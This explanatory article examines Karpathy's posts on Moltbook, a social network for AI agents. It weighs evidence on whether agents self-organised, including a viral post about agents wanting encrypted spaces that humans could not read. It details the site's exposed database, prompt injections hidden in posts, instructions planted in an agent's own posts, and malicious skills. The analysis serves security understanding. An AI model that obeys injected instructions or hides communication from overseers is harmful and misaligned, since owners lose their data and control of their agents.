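# Andrej Karpathy's reactions to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

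## What Moltbook was and what Karpathy wrote about it

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, laid out much like Reddit. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it browse, run programs or post. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Matt Schlicht, a technologist (Lichtenberg, 2026), launched the site on Wednesday 28 January 2026, and more than 10,000 agents joined within two days. People could watch, but in principle only agents could post. Meta bought the site six weeks later.

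On Friday 30 January the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote two posts about Moltbook on X. In the first he called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. A takeoff is a period in which AI abilities grow so fast that people may lose control of events. In the second post he called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" and conceded a long list of faults, but still defended his interest in it. People often say that he was enthusiastic at first and then retreated because the site's open database was discovered, but that account gets the order of events wrong and leaves out most of the second post.

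### How an agent took part

Most participants ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Steinberger had earlier called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which gave the forum its name. The program acts on behalf of its owner, the person who sets up an agent, gives it instructions and registers it on Moltbook. Ma (2026), in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*, a Fortune story, reports that its uses include managing calendars, shopping online, reading files, writing email and sending WhatsApp messages.

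Moltbook relied on two features of OpenClaw. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent to work through a checklist, by default every 30 minutes, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function*, a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts. The software developer Simon Willison went through the joining procedure on his blog on 30 January. From Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, and from Zerhoudi and colleagues, the sequence is as follows:

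1. The owner sets up an agent, gives it access to whatever accounts and files it will need, and sends it a message with a link to Moltbook's skill file.
2. The agent downloads the file and uses the commands in it to register through the site's programming interface, the channel by which programs rather than people use a site. A single request is enough, with no login. The agent gets an API key (a secret string that lets a program act as a given account) and a claim link for its owner.
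3. The owner follows the claim link and confirms ownership with a post on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe a check by email.
4. The agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. From then on it regularly fetches a second file from Moltbook's server and carries out the steps in it: read the feed, perhaps comment on something, perhaps write a new post.

When Karpathy wrote about Moltbook, its instructions had agents check in once four or more hours had passed since their last visit, as the copy Willison made on 30 January shows. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the files and dated the change to 30 minutes to 5 February. Accounts of the site usually give the interval as about 30 minutes, which is correct for most of its early life. That figure may have spread because OpenClaw's own timer already ran every half hour.

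The post on X links an agent to a person's account, but it doesn't show that an LLM, rather than the person, wrote what the agent's account later publishes.

Agents could start threads, comment, vote, and open topic forums called submolts. Willison found a lot of what he called "science fiction slop", in which agents pondered their own consciousness, but also useful technical notes, including one from an agent that had learned to control its owner's Android phone remotely. His screenshot of the front page shows 32,912 agents, 2,364 submolts, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. There were more than ten times as many agents as posts, so at least nine in ten registered agents had not yet started a thread.

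Schlicht built the site by vibe coding, a term Karpathy coined in February 2025 for having an AI write software without reviewing the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of how it got into the site's database, quotes Schlicht's statement on X: "I didn't write a single line of code."

### Karpathy's standing and his earlier view of agents

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had about 1.9 million followers on X at the time. (He has since moved to Anthropic, which readers debated in the Hacker News thread *I've joined Anthropic*.) His praise was surprising because he had recently been urging people to temper their excitement about agents. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. He also argued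 that AGI, or AI with general abilities comparable to a person's, would blend into two and a half centuries of roughly 2% economic growth. That leaves little room for a takeoff, yet he used the word "takeoff" less than four months later. He did think that something had changed in between. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

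### The first post

Guo's *When AI Agents Go Social* dates Karpathy's first post to 30 January. In the first of its two sentences, Karpathy called what was going on at Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". This is more hedged than the headlines suggested. "Sci-fi" and "adjacent" both put some distance between Moltbook and an actual takeoff, and "recently" limits the comparison to things he had seen not long before.

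The other sentence states a fact without hedging. Karpathy wrote that people's agents were "self-organizing" on a Reddit-like site for AIs and discussing various topics, "e.g. even how to speak privately". If true, this would make the site resemble a takeoff story, because agents that arrange their own affairs and look for ways to do so out of human sight are close to what people who worry about losing control of AI have in mind. Agents chatting because they were following a checklist would only be a curiosity.

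As evidence for the part about private speech, he quoted a post by a user called valens (@suppvalen). Valens had shared what looked like an agent's request for end-to-end encrypted spaces where "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read what agents wrote to each other unless the agents chose to share it, and had added "it's over". Latent Space's *[AINews] Moltbook*, a newsletter that rounded up the day's reactions, listed the post as viral and called private communication between agents the "red line" that people noticed first. Karpathy had picked an example that was already alarming other people, but according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots he quoted turned out to be fake.

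### The second post

Late the same day, Karpathy replied to his critics at much greater length. He began by saying that people were accusing him of overhyping a site that everyone had already heard too much about "today". He said reactions had ranged from "how is this interesting at all" to "it's so over".

He then conceded that much of the activity was "garbage", by which he meant spam, scams, low-grade AI text and cryptocurrency promotion. He described privacy and security as a "wild west" of prompt injection attacks. Prompt injection is text written so that an agent reading it will treat it as an instruction, and on a forum read by agents, any post or comment can contain it. He also wrote that a lot of the content was "explicitly prompted and fake", the work of people trying to turn attention into advertising revenue. X pays popular accounts a share of that revenue, so a frightening screenshot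 could earn money for whoever posted it. He also acknowledged that people had set LLMs talking to each other in a loop before.

Karpathy ended these concessions with "So yes it's a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their own computers. He had run his in an isolated environment, and "even then I was scared". He warned that anyone who did otherwise was putting their computer and private data at high risk. His warning is more about running OpenClaw on one's own machine and connecting it to Moltbook than about the quality of the forum.

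Karpathy's first reason for taking Moltbook seriously was its scale. He wrote that nobody had seen this many LLM agents ("150,000 atm!") connected through a "global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad", a lasting store of text that many agents read and write. He added that each agent was now fairly capable by itself and brought its own data, tools and instructions, so the network was more than many copies of one chatbot. Willison's screenshot from the same day shows less than a quarter of Karpathy's figure, so sign-ups were rising fast, but a sign-up is weak evidence of an active agent because it took only one request to the site.

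Karpathy then cited a tweet from a few days earlier that attributed most arguments about AI to a difference in focus. Some people consider the "current point" that the technology has reached, and others its "current slope". Those who look at the point judge Moltbook by what was on it that Friday and see rubbish, while those who look at the slope ask how quickly agents are improving and spreading, and what a similar network will be like when its members are better and number in the millions. Karpathy conceded the argument about the point and based his case on the slope. The distinction was reasonable, but it made his position harder to test, since nothing found on a two-day-old website could count heavily against it.

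Karpathy thought the "second order effects" of agent networks with a shared scratchpad were very difficult to anticipate. He did not know whether a coordinated "skynet", the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was coming, but he wrote that the scene "type checks" as the early stages of much takeoff fiction, "the toddler version". In programming, a value type-checks when it has the right form for its slot, whatever its content, so he was pointing out a resemblance, not making a forecast. He was sure of a more mundane problem: "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

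He also listed stranger possibilities, without putting odds on any of them:

- "viruses of text", passages that get an agent to pass them on to other agents
- "gain of function" on jailbreaks, a phrase from virology; a jailbreak is wording that gets an LLM to ignore its restrictions, and the worry is that such wording grows more potent as agents spread it
- "weird attractor states", subjects that LLMs slide into and stay in when they talk among themselves (Platformer mentions the documented tendency of Anthropic's Claude, which many Moltbook agents used, to spiral into talk of consciousness)
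- correlated activity like that of a botnet, a mass of hijacked computers all doing the same thing at once
- delusions or psychosis, in agents and in people

Most of these depend on agents reading one another's text, so the scratchpad mattered a lot to Karpathy. He wrote that "it's very hard to tell" because the experiment was "running live".

In his last line, Karpathy conceded that he might be overhyping "what you see today", but he was "pretty sure" he was not overhyping "large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle".

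### The order of events

In a story of 6 February, the Associated Press (2026) summarized the two posts in one sentence, saying that Karpathy had called Moltbook the most incredible thing of its kind he had recently seen, "but later backtracked his enthusiasm", calling it a dumpster fire. By then, problems with the site's database had been in the news for several days. 404 Media had reported that a misconfiguration would let anyone take control of any agent on the site, and Wiz had published its own findings. The dates rule out these reports as the reason Karpathy changed his mind, though readers could easily have assumed they were.

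| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 30 January | Karpathy writes his first post | Guo |
| Late Friday 30 January | Karpathy writes his second post | Ma |
| Saturday 31 January | 404 Media reports the exposed database | 404 Media |
| Saturday 31 January, 17:51 UTC (12:51 PM Eastern) | Fortune runs a story that quotes "dumpster fire" | Ma |
| Saturday 31 January, 21:48 UTC | Wiz first contacts Moltbook | Wiz |
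| Sunday 1 February, 01:00 UTC | The last of the fixes is in place | Wiz |

Fortune's time stamp is nearly four hours earlier than Wiz's first message. The stamp alone would be weak evidence, because editors can add to a web story after publication, but Ma also dated the second post to "late Friday", and did so again two days later in a follow-up, Ma (2026), *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another*. That date is also before the day of 404 Media's report. The post's wording is consistent with this timing. Karpathy wrote that people had heard too much about the site "today", and his long list of security complaints didn't mention a database, which would be odd if the database had prompted him to write.

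The mistake probably comes partly from how readers came across the two posts. Wiz quoted only the first, in which Karpathy praised Moltbook, as an example of the excitement that its findings then undercut. On 2 February, Fortune (2026) reported those findings in a story that also covered Karpathy's warning. Anyone who saw the praise in one place and the warning next to the leak in another would naturally assume the leak came between the two posts.

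The Associated Press quoted Karpathy accurately in reporting that he later "backtracked", though "later" meant only hours. He did back down, but only about the state of the site at the time. His admission that much of the content was prompted or fake is also hard to reconcile with "self-organizing", a word he neither repeated nor withdrew. But he kept the comparison with takeoff fiction, still as a "toddler version", and restated his larger claim about agent networks more firmly than before. The earliest press reports reflected this better than the later Associated Press summary. Ma's story of 31 January led with the unprecedented scale and mentioned the dumpster fire in half a sentence, and the follow-up on 2 February omitted the phrase and presented Karpathy as giving a warning.

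## Were the agents organising themselves?

### The post about private spaces

Karpathy's one example of agents discussing "how to speak privately" was the post valens had shared about an agent that wanted encrypted spaces. An account named eudaemon_0 replied to him on X, "I'm the agent who wrote that post about E2E encryption." It said that people had misread the screenshot, and that its owner, calco_io, could read everything it wrote, including encrypted messages. It said the encryption was part of a product called ClaudeConnect and was meant to keep third parties out of conversations between agent and owner, much as two people use Signal.

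If the reply is honest, the post was real, which appears to conflict with Platformer's statement that the screenshots Karpathy quoted were fake. But Platformer used "fake" broadly enough to include posts about private communication that "appear to have been promoting commercial services", so a real post that advertised something would count as fake.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his finding that two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the other was "a post that doesn't exist". The quotation doesn't identify the posts, but the one Karpathy picked was probably one of the two linked to marketers, since eudaemon_0's explanation of it named an encrypted messaging product.

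Critics of Moltbook used "fake" for at least four different things:

- A screenshot of a post that never existed, like one of Stewart's three.
- Text that a person wrote and published through an agent's account. Wiz found that an ordinary web request was enough to do this.
- Text that an agent wrote because a person told it to. The Daily Dot describes an X user who posted screenshots of themselves directing their bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity".
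- Text that an agent wrote without a specific request, but which serves its owner. An agent whose files are full of its owner's messaging app will probably bring up messaging.

Any of these except the invented screenshot could describe eudaemon_0's post. According to the reply to Karpathy, the agent had worked with its owner "every step of the way", which suggests the owner was closely involved, but the owner could have written the reply too. If a person wrote the post, it is not evidence for Karpathy's claim. If an agent wrote it to promote a product, then agents were discussing private channels, but not on their own behalf.

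Even a spontaneous request for privacy would be weak evidence of a wish to escape notice. Fortune (2026) pointed out that LLMs learn from sites such as Reddit, where people constantly ask to move conversations into private messages. Stewart did not think everything on the site was fake, and told the Associated Press that it was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

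### How many agents there were

Karpathy's figure of 150,000 agents counted registrations. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) downloaded the site's posts and comments through its API and found that 6,159 agents, about 4% of 150,000, had posted or commented by 11:30 UTC on 31 January, a few hours after Karpathy's second post.

Wiz found 1.5 million agents in the exposed database but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site put no limit on registrations, so anyone could add a million agents with a short script. If the same ratio had held when Karpathy wrote, the 150,000 agents he cited would have belonged to about 1,700 people. Nobody measured the ratio that day, though, and the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. It would be the same if a few people had registered nearly all the agents and everyone else had one.

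Zerhoudi and colleagues got a very different result from agent profiles. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and all but eight had a single agent. The two results are compatible if most of the mass-registered agents never did anything, because Wiz counted database rows while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected agents with visible activity. They also concluded that the site had no bot farms, but the profiles are not enough to show that. The median linked X account had no followers, 71% had neither a picture nor a biography, and one person can open many such accounts.

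Registrations kept growing after the database was closed to outsiders. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites the site's own total of more than 2.6 million on 12 February.

| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Agents on the site, according to Karpathy | 150,000 | Karpathy's second post |
| To 31 January | Agents that had posted or commented | 6,159 | Holtz |
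| About 31 January | Registered agents | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| About 31 January | Owners of those agents | 17,000 | Wiz |
| 12 February | Registered agents | 2.6 million | Li, Ma and colleagues |
| To 9 March | Agents that had written a post | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| To 9 March | X accounts linked to agents | 106,916 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

The 88-to-1 ratio of agents to people shows that far fewer people than agents were involved, and that the headline numbers meant very little. People often cited it as proof that humans were behind the posts, but it doesn't show who wrote them. If anything, a high ratio suggests automation, because somebody with 88 agents has less time to write for each of them than somebody with one.

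The speed of the replies also suggests that software posted them. Holtz found that the median first comment arrived 24 seconds after the post, and Zerhoudi and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found 55 seconds. People cannot read and type that fast across hundreds of thousands of threads. But the software need not have been an agent making decisions. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of another message, and seven templates, including two versions of an advertisement for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1% of all messages.

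Moltbook later tried to test whether its posters were AIs. On 25 February it added a maths puzzle to its instructions, which an agent had to solve before a new post became public. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after. Posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629, the share that the site flagged as spam nearly doubled to 15.6%, and two-thirds of posts got stuck as "pending". The site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the surge, but it failed to stop the spam. The puzzle also could not show who wrote a post, because a person can hand it to a chatbot, and an agent that solves it may still be publishing its owner's words.

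### Using timing to find the people

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, made the most direct attempt to separate human-driven posts from autonomous ones. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give well above 1.

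Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Of these, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that made the site famous. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. The talk of consciousness, the invented religion Crustafarianism and the cryptocurrency promotion all started with agents that posted irregularly. Li could not classify the agent that started the theme most relevant to Karpathy's post, secret languages between agents. After the site's outage in early February, that theme's share of posts fell only from 0.75% to 0.48%, whereas hostility to humans fell to about a seventh of its earlier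 share. Li rated the secret-language theme "mixed".

The method has a serious problem. The heartbeat prompts an agent to check the site regularly, but the agent decides whether to post. Suppose an agent checks in at exactly regular intervals and posts with probability *p* each time. The number of check-ins from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1−*p*). This is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half of its check-ins, with no human intervention, has a coefficient of 0.71, so the method does not class it as autonomous.

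The switch from four-hour to 30-minute check-ins also came midway through Li's two weeks. If half of that agent's gaps come from before the change and half from after, its score rises to about 1.2, and it counts as human-influenced under Li's rule. So the 15.3% is probably too low and the 54.8% too high, perhaps by a lot.

Li had no posts of known authorship to check the labels against, and neither the content of posts nor the owners' profiles were related to the labels. The validation therefore rests on the outage, after which people had to log their agents in again. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, and the data include comments dated 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. The test is also weak because Li gives two opposite accounts of which agents came back first, and either result would count as a pass. In one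 account, human-influenced agents returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, while in the other, agents on a heartbeat resumed before their owners did.

Zerhoudi and colleagues even read irregular timing as a sign of automation. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study and found that 99 were irregular, with bursts of activity followed by silence. The busiest agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Unlike Li, they counted comments as well as posts, so the two sets of figures don't directly contradict each other. But they do show that irregularity can't be a reliable sign that a human is directing an agent. A script that somebody starts now and then produces the same pattern.

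Li's evidence of coordinated manipulation is stronger because it doesn't depend on the classes. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments in the first part of the data. They posted nearly all of these 131,399 comments on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so somebody was almost certainly running them together.

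### Whether the agents influenced one another

Even if software wrote most of the text, the agents did not necessarily organise themselves. To do so, they would have had to change one another's behaviour, and those changes would have had to produce some collective result. Most of the research finds very little of this.

On 30 January, the day Karpathy wrote, agents created 4,464 communities, according to Holtz, which must have looked like a society forming. But by the next morning, only 486 of the site's 4,532 communities had any posts. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments got no reply, and the longest chain of replies was five deep.

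Agents answered each other somewhat more in those first days than later. Holtz found that when one agent replied to another, the other replied back in 19.7% of cases. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a rate of 3.3% over 40 days, and Ning Li found 1.1%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Holtz counted replies to comments and Li counted only comments on posts. Even the early figure is low compared with the 30% to 70% that Holtz cites from earlier research on some human networks.

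Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested influence more directly. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how similar posts were. To test the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most approval and the three with the least, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random. The results were almost identical, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote about.

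Their other main test was whether an agent's posts became more like a post it had commented on. They compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after, and found that the later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. No lasting leaders appeared either, because the most influential agents changed from day to day.

These tests have good baselines, but they only cover agents that posted a lot, and on Moltbook those may well have been the crudest scripts. Li and colleagues also assumed that no humans took part, though Wiz had already shown that this assumption was unsafe.

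Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *MoltNet*. They combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from the site's first month, and reported that agents respond to rewards and enforce norms much as people do.

To study rewards, they found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma (the site's running score of approval) and fell steadily to about 35% among agents with a karma of 5. One would expect this pattern if success encouraged agents to post, but also if agents that kept running for longer simply collected more karma. The study included no shuffled comparison to rule out the second explanation.

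Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents drifted further from their own profile descriptions after their most popular post. This is compatible with the finding that votes don't affect content, because an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards whatever won it votes. Cryptocurrency posts could also explain the drift. Short blocks of code that claimed units of a Moltbook cryptocurrency called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that started posting these would look less like its profile regardless of its votes.

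The evidence for norms comes from complaints about the same flood of mbc-20 posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed mbc-20 in communities meant for other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints, such as one that every other post was "mint spam". Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at votes and arguments instead, and found no enforcement of norms. Only 1,084 downvotes were cast on 6.7 million comments.

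Both can be right, since agents can complain about spam without doing anything about it. They did complain, in about three of every 10,000 posts. But cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell by 83% only after 14 February, when the site's owners added a rule against them to the instructions.

That episode is one of several in which Zerhoudi and colleagues traced behaviour to the instruction files. About 63% of posts went to a single community, "general", the only one ever named in the files' example code. Agents hardly ever upvoted comments when this was only a recommendation in the files, and did so slightly more once it became a step in the checklist. When the owners capped what newcomers could do on their first day, the average number of actions fell from about 33 to 4, though this is weaker evidence about the agents themselves because the rules limited how much they could do. These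 are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and other things were changing too, but the pattern is consistent.

The phrase "my human" shows how easily one could mistake an instruction for a culture. It appeared in roughly 9% of the messages Holtz collected, and Holtz thought it had emerged as a norm on the platform. But Ning Li found it in the skill file that every agent downloaded on joining, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

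Karpathy's description of the agents on Moltbook as "self-organizing" was mostly wrong. Their activity followed the site's checklist, their owners' aims and the tendencies of the underlying models, and they had little measurable effect on one another. Karpathy could not have known most of this on 30 January, but he still stated as fact that the agents were self-organizing.

### How commentators explained it

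Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former technology chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued that Moltbook was people speaking to each other through their agents. This fits the messaging advertisements and the four coordinated accounts well, but the bulk of the site less so. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no overlap between the words owners used to describe themselves on X, such as "founder" and "crypto", and the words their agents used to describe themselves, such as "helpful". In the MoltNet data, only 5.8% of posts closely matched the agent's own profile, compared with the 5% expected from random pairing. A profile is a poor guide to what an owner wants on a given day, but if owners were speaking through their agents, most contributed little of their own to the posts.

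Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, saw the site as a shared fiction. He thought the LLMs were playing along with a setting that resembled a science-fiction story, which made it hard to separate role-play from anything else. The subject matter supports this. Holtz found words related to identity or the self in 68.1% of distinct messages, though common words on the list, such as "think" and "feel", inflate the figure. But if agents' writing barely changed after they engaged with each other, as the results on influence suggest, the agents probably each arrived with much the same story because of their similar training and instructions, rather than building one together.

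*MIT Technology Review* called the episode "AI theater", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* took a similar view. That description fits the screenshots, which people selected and sometimes staged for an audience on X, but hardly anyone was watching most of what happened on the site. Nearly half of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected received no comments or votes, and a great many consisted of the cryptocurrency code.

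The blogger Scott Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part in Moltbook, and it wrote comments "pretty similar to all the others". One agent is a tiny sample, and it could read the other comments before writing its own, so some of the similarity may be imitation. Still, his test is good evidence that the typical Moltbook comment didn't need a human author, because an ordinary LLM produced similar comments with little help. It is much weaker evidence on whether the agents were acting on their own initiative, since Alexander's agent took part because he had asked it to.

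## How dangerous was the software?

Karpathy's warning that running this software put people's computers and private data at high risk held up much better than his claim about agents organising themselves. Moltbook could leak the data it stored, hostile text could hijack an agent that read it, and an extension the owner installed could contain malware. The leak came from a fault in one website that took about three hours to repair. Hostile text and harmful extensions are problems with OpenClaw itself and would exist without Moltbook.

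### The open database

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. Sites that use Supabase often include a key in the code they send to visitors' browsers. This is safe if the developer has set rules about which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so the key in its public code gave anyone access to the whole database without a login.

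The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the problem and tried for hours to reach the site before announcing on X that the database was open. 404 Media reported it on 31 January. Wiz found it separately and contacted Moltbook that evening. According to Wiz, about 4.75 million records were open, including:

- API keys for all 1.5 million registered agents
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to outside services such as OpenAI's

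Outsiders could also change the site's content, which Wiz confirmed by editing a post. This was arguably worse than the leak, because thousands of agents read the posts and an attacker could have added instructions for those agents to any post.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that API keys and email addresses are open |
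| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the records of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open records, including over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the rest |

These repairs stopped outsiders from copying more keys, but they did not cancel any already copied. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* quotes O'Reilly explaining that replacing the keys would lock every agent out, and that Moltbook could send new keys only if it had contact details for the owners. O'Reilly assumed the old keys still worked, but he didn't know, because Schlicht had stopped replying to him.

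Reports differ on how many email addresses leaked. Reuters' *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (2026) gives more than 6,000 owners, while Wiz gives 35,000 addresses. Both figures can be right, because 29,631 of the addresses belonged to people who had signed up for early access to another Moltbook product, a service for building apps for agents. Adding Reuters' 6,000 owners gives about 35,600. Most of the people whose addresses leaked may therefore never have had an agent on the site. Reuters' figure is also below Wiz's count of 17,000 owners, probably because many owners' records contained an X account but no email address.

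O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 agents. The database also contained the codes for claiming the rest, so a stranger could have claimed any of those agents before its owner did. The number of verified agents is close to the number of owners, which suggests that most of the 1.5 million agents had no confirmed owner.

### Karpathy's own agent

O'Reilly said on X, in an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Welcome to Moltbook*, that the open keys would let anyone post as any agent, "Including yours @karpathy". He pointed to Karpathy's large following and imagined cryptocurrency scams, inflammatory political statements or fake opinions on AI safety that seemed to come from Karpathy. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that a correction "would never fully catch up".

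The attack O'Reilly described was hypothetical. The key controlled the agent's Moltbook account but did not give access to Karpathy's X account or his computer, so the most obvious risk was to his reputation. O'Reilly also pointed out that agents trust their own earlier posts, so an attacker with the key could plant instructions there for the agent to find later. A leak from the website could therefore lead to an attack on the owner's machine.

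### Vibe coding as a cause

Gal Nagli of Wiz blamed the open database on Schlicht having vibe-coded the whole site. In Nolan (2026), *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Nagli calls the fault "a very simple exposure" that Wiz had also found in many other vibe-coded apps. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that with vibe coding "many times people forget the basics of security", a remark Cyber Daily also carried.

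Vibe coding probably explains why nobody at Moltbook noticed the missing rules, since Wiz found the problem within minutes of looking. But Nagli gave no figures for sites that people had programmed themselves, so his experience doesn't show that vibe-coded sites have this fault more often. O'Reilly said the kinds of flaws he found in OpenClaw had plagued ordinary software for decades, and that experienced developers overlook them too.

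Schlicht's response is better evidence against vibe coding. When O'Reilly told him about the flaws, he said he would have AI try to fix them. OpenClaw had a similar weakness. Its creator, Steinberger, has said, "I ship code I never read". A typical Moltbook user therefore relied on an agent and a website whose makers had not read all their own code.

### Hostile text

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its owner's instructions and the text it reads in the same form, and can't reliably tell which of them to obey. Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" in June 2025 for the combination that makes this dangerous:

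- access to private data
- exposure to text from untrusted sources
- a way to send information out

An attacker can use an agent to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text that could contain the attacker's instructions, and can send information out. A typical OpenClaw agent on Moltbook met all three conditions because it had access to its owner's email or files, read strangers' posts, and could publish its own. Ma noted that sensitive information could also leak through the forum itself.

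Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* points out that Moltbook also routinely exposed agents to hostile text, because the heartbeat kept them fetching strangers' posts without any further action by their owners. Willison also worried about the instruction file that agents downloaded every few hours, since anyone who took over the site could use it to give orders to all of them. The database flaw came close to allowing this. Wiz showed that outsiders could rewrite posts, but did not show that they could rewrite the instruction file.

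Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) added lasting memory as a fourth danger. OpenClaw can remember material for weeks, and it stored web text, skill output and its owner's commands in the same way, without recording which to trust. Hostile text could therefore take effect long after the agent read it, when the owner would have little chance of connecting the effect to the text. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, and its article analyzes OpenClaw's design but does not report any attacks the company had observed.

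Other researchers did find attempted attacks on Moltbook. *The rise of Moltbook* reports that a team at Simula Research Laboratory found hidden prompt injections in 506 posts, or 2.6% of its sample. At that rate, an agent that read 27 random posts would have had about an even chance of encountering at least one.

An agent that encounters a malicious instruction does not necessarily follow it. Lucas Valbuena ran OpenClaw through a security test called ZeroLeaks and reported that 91% of the injection attempts succeeded. That was one person's test, and the result would depend heavily on which LLM the agent used. Willison thought the latest models were better at refusing malicious instructions but still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe".

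Mowshowitz advised never giving information worth stealing to an agent connected to Moltbook. This follows directly from the trifecta, because it keeps private data away from the agent.

### Harmful extensions

ClawHub is a public site where OpenClaw users can download skills that other people have written. A skill runs with all of the agent's access, so a malicious one can reach whatever the agent can.

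O'Reilly demonstrated the problem in late January, while the program was still called Moltbot. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how he published a harmless fake skill, "What Would Elon Do", and raised its download count by 4,000 to make it look popular. People who used it got a message saying they had fallen for it.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that attackers published 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January, and many more from 31 January to 2 February. Most posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading and tried to install software that steals passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan's count of 14 probably comes from an early version of the report, which its author, Paul McCarty, kept updating.

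McCarty's final figure was 386. His report describes this as the size of the second wave, but it is more likely the total, because his breakdown by account includes publishers from the first wave and also adds up to 386. The figure also overstates the variety of the attacks, since a single account published 354 of the skills, many of them near-copies, including 28 versions of one supposed updater. That account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but O'Reilly had just shown how easy it was to inflate the download count, so the number of victims could be much lower.

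Estimates of how common malicious skills were also vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, found that 49 of them, or 1.9%, were likely to be malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the first weeks. Mass uploads could explain much of the gap, since 354 skills from one account would make up 12% of a catalogue of 2,900.

McCarty found no evidence that ClawHub was scanning skills for malware. ClawHub later added automatic scanning, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had got past it between February and May. OpenClaw deleted the skills after Unit 42 reported them.

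### The case against using it at all

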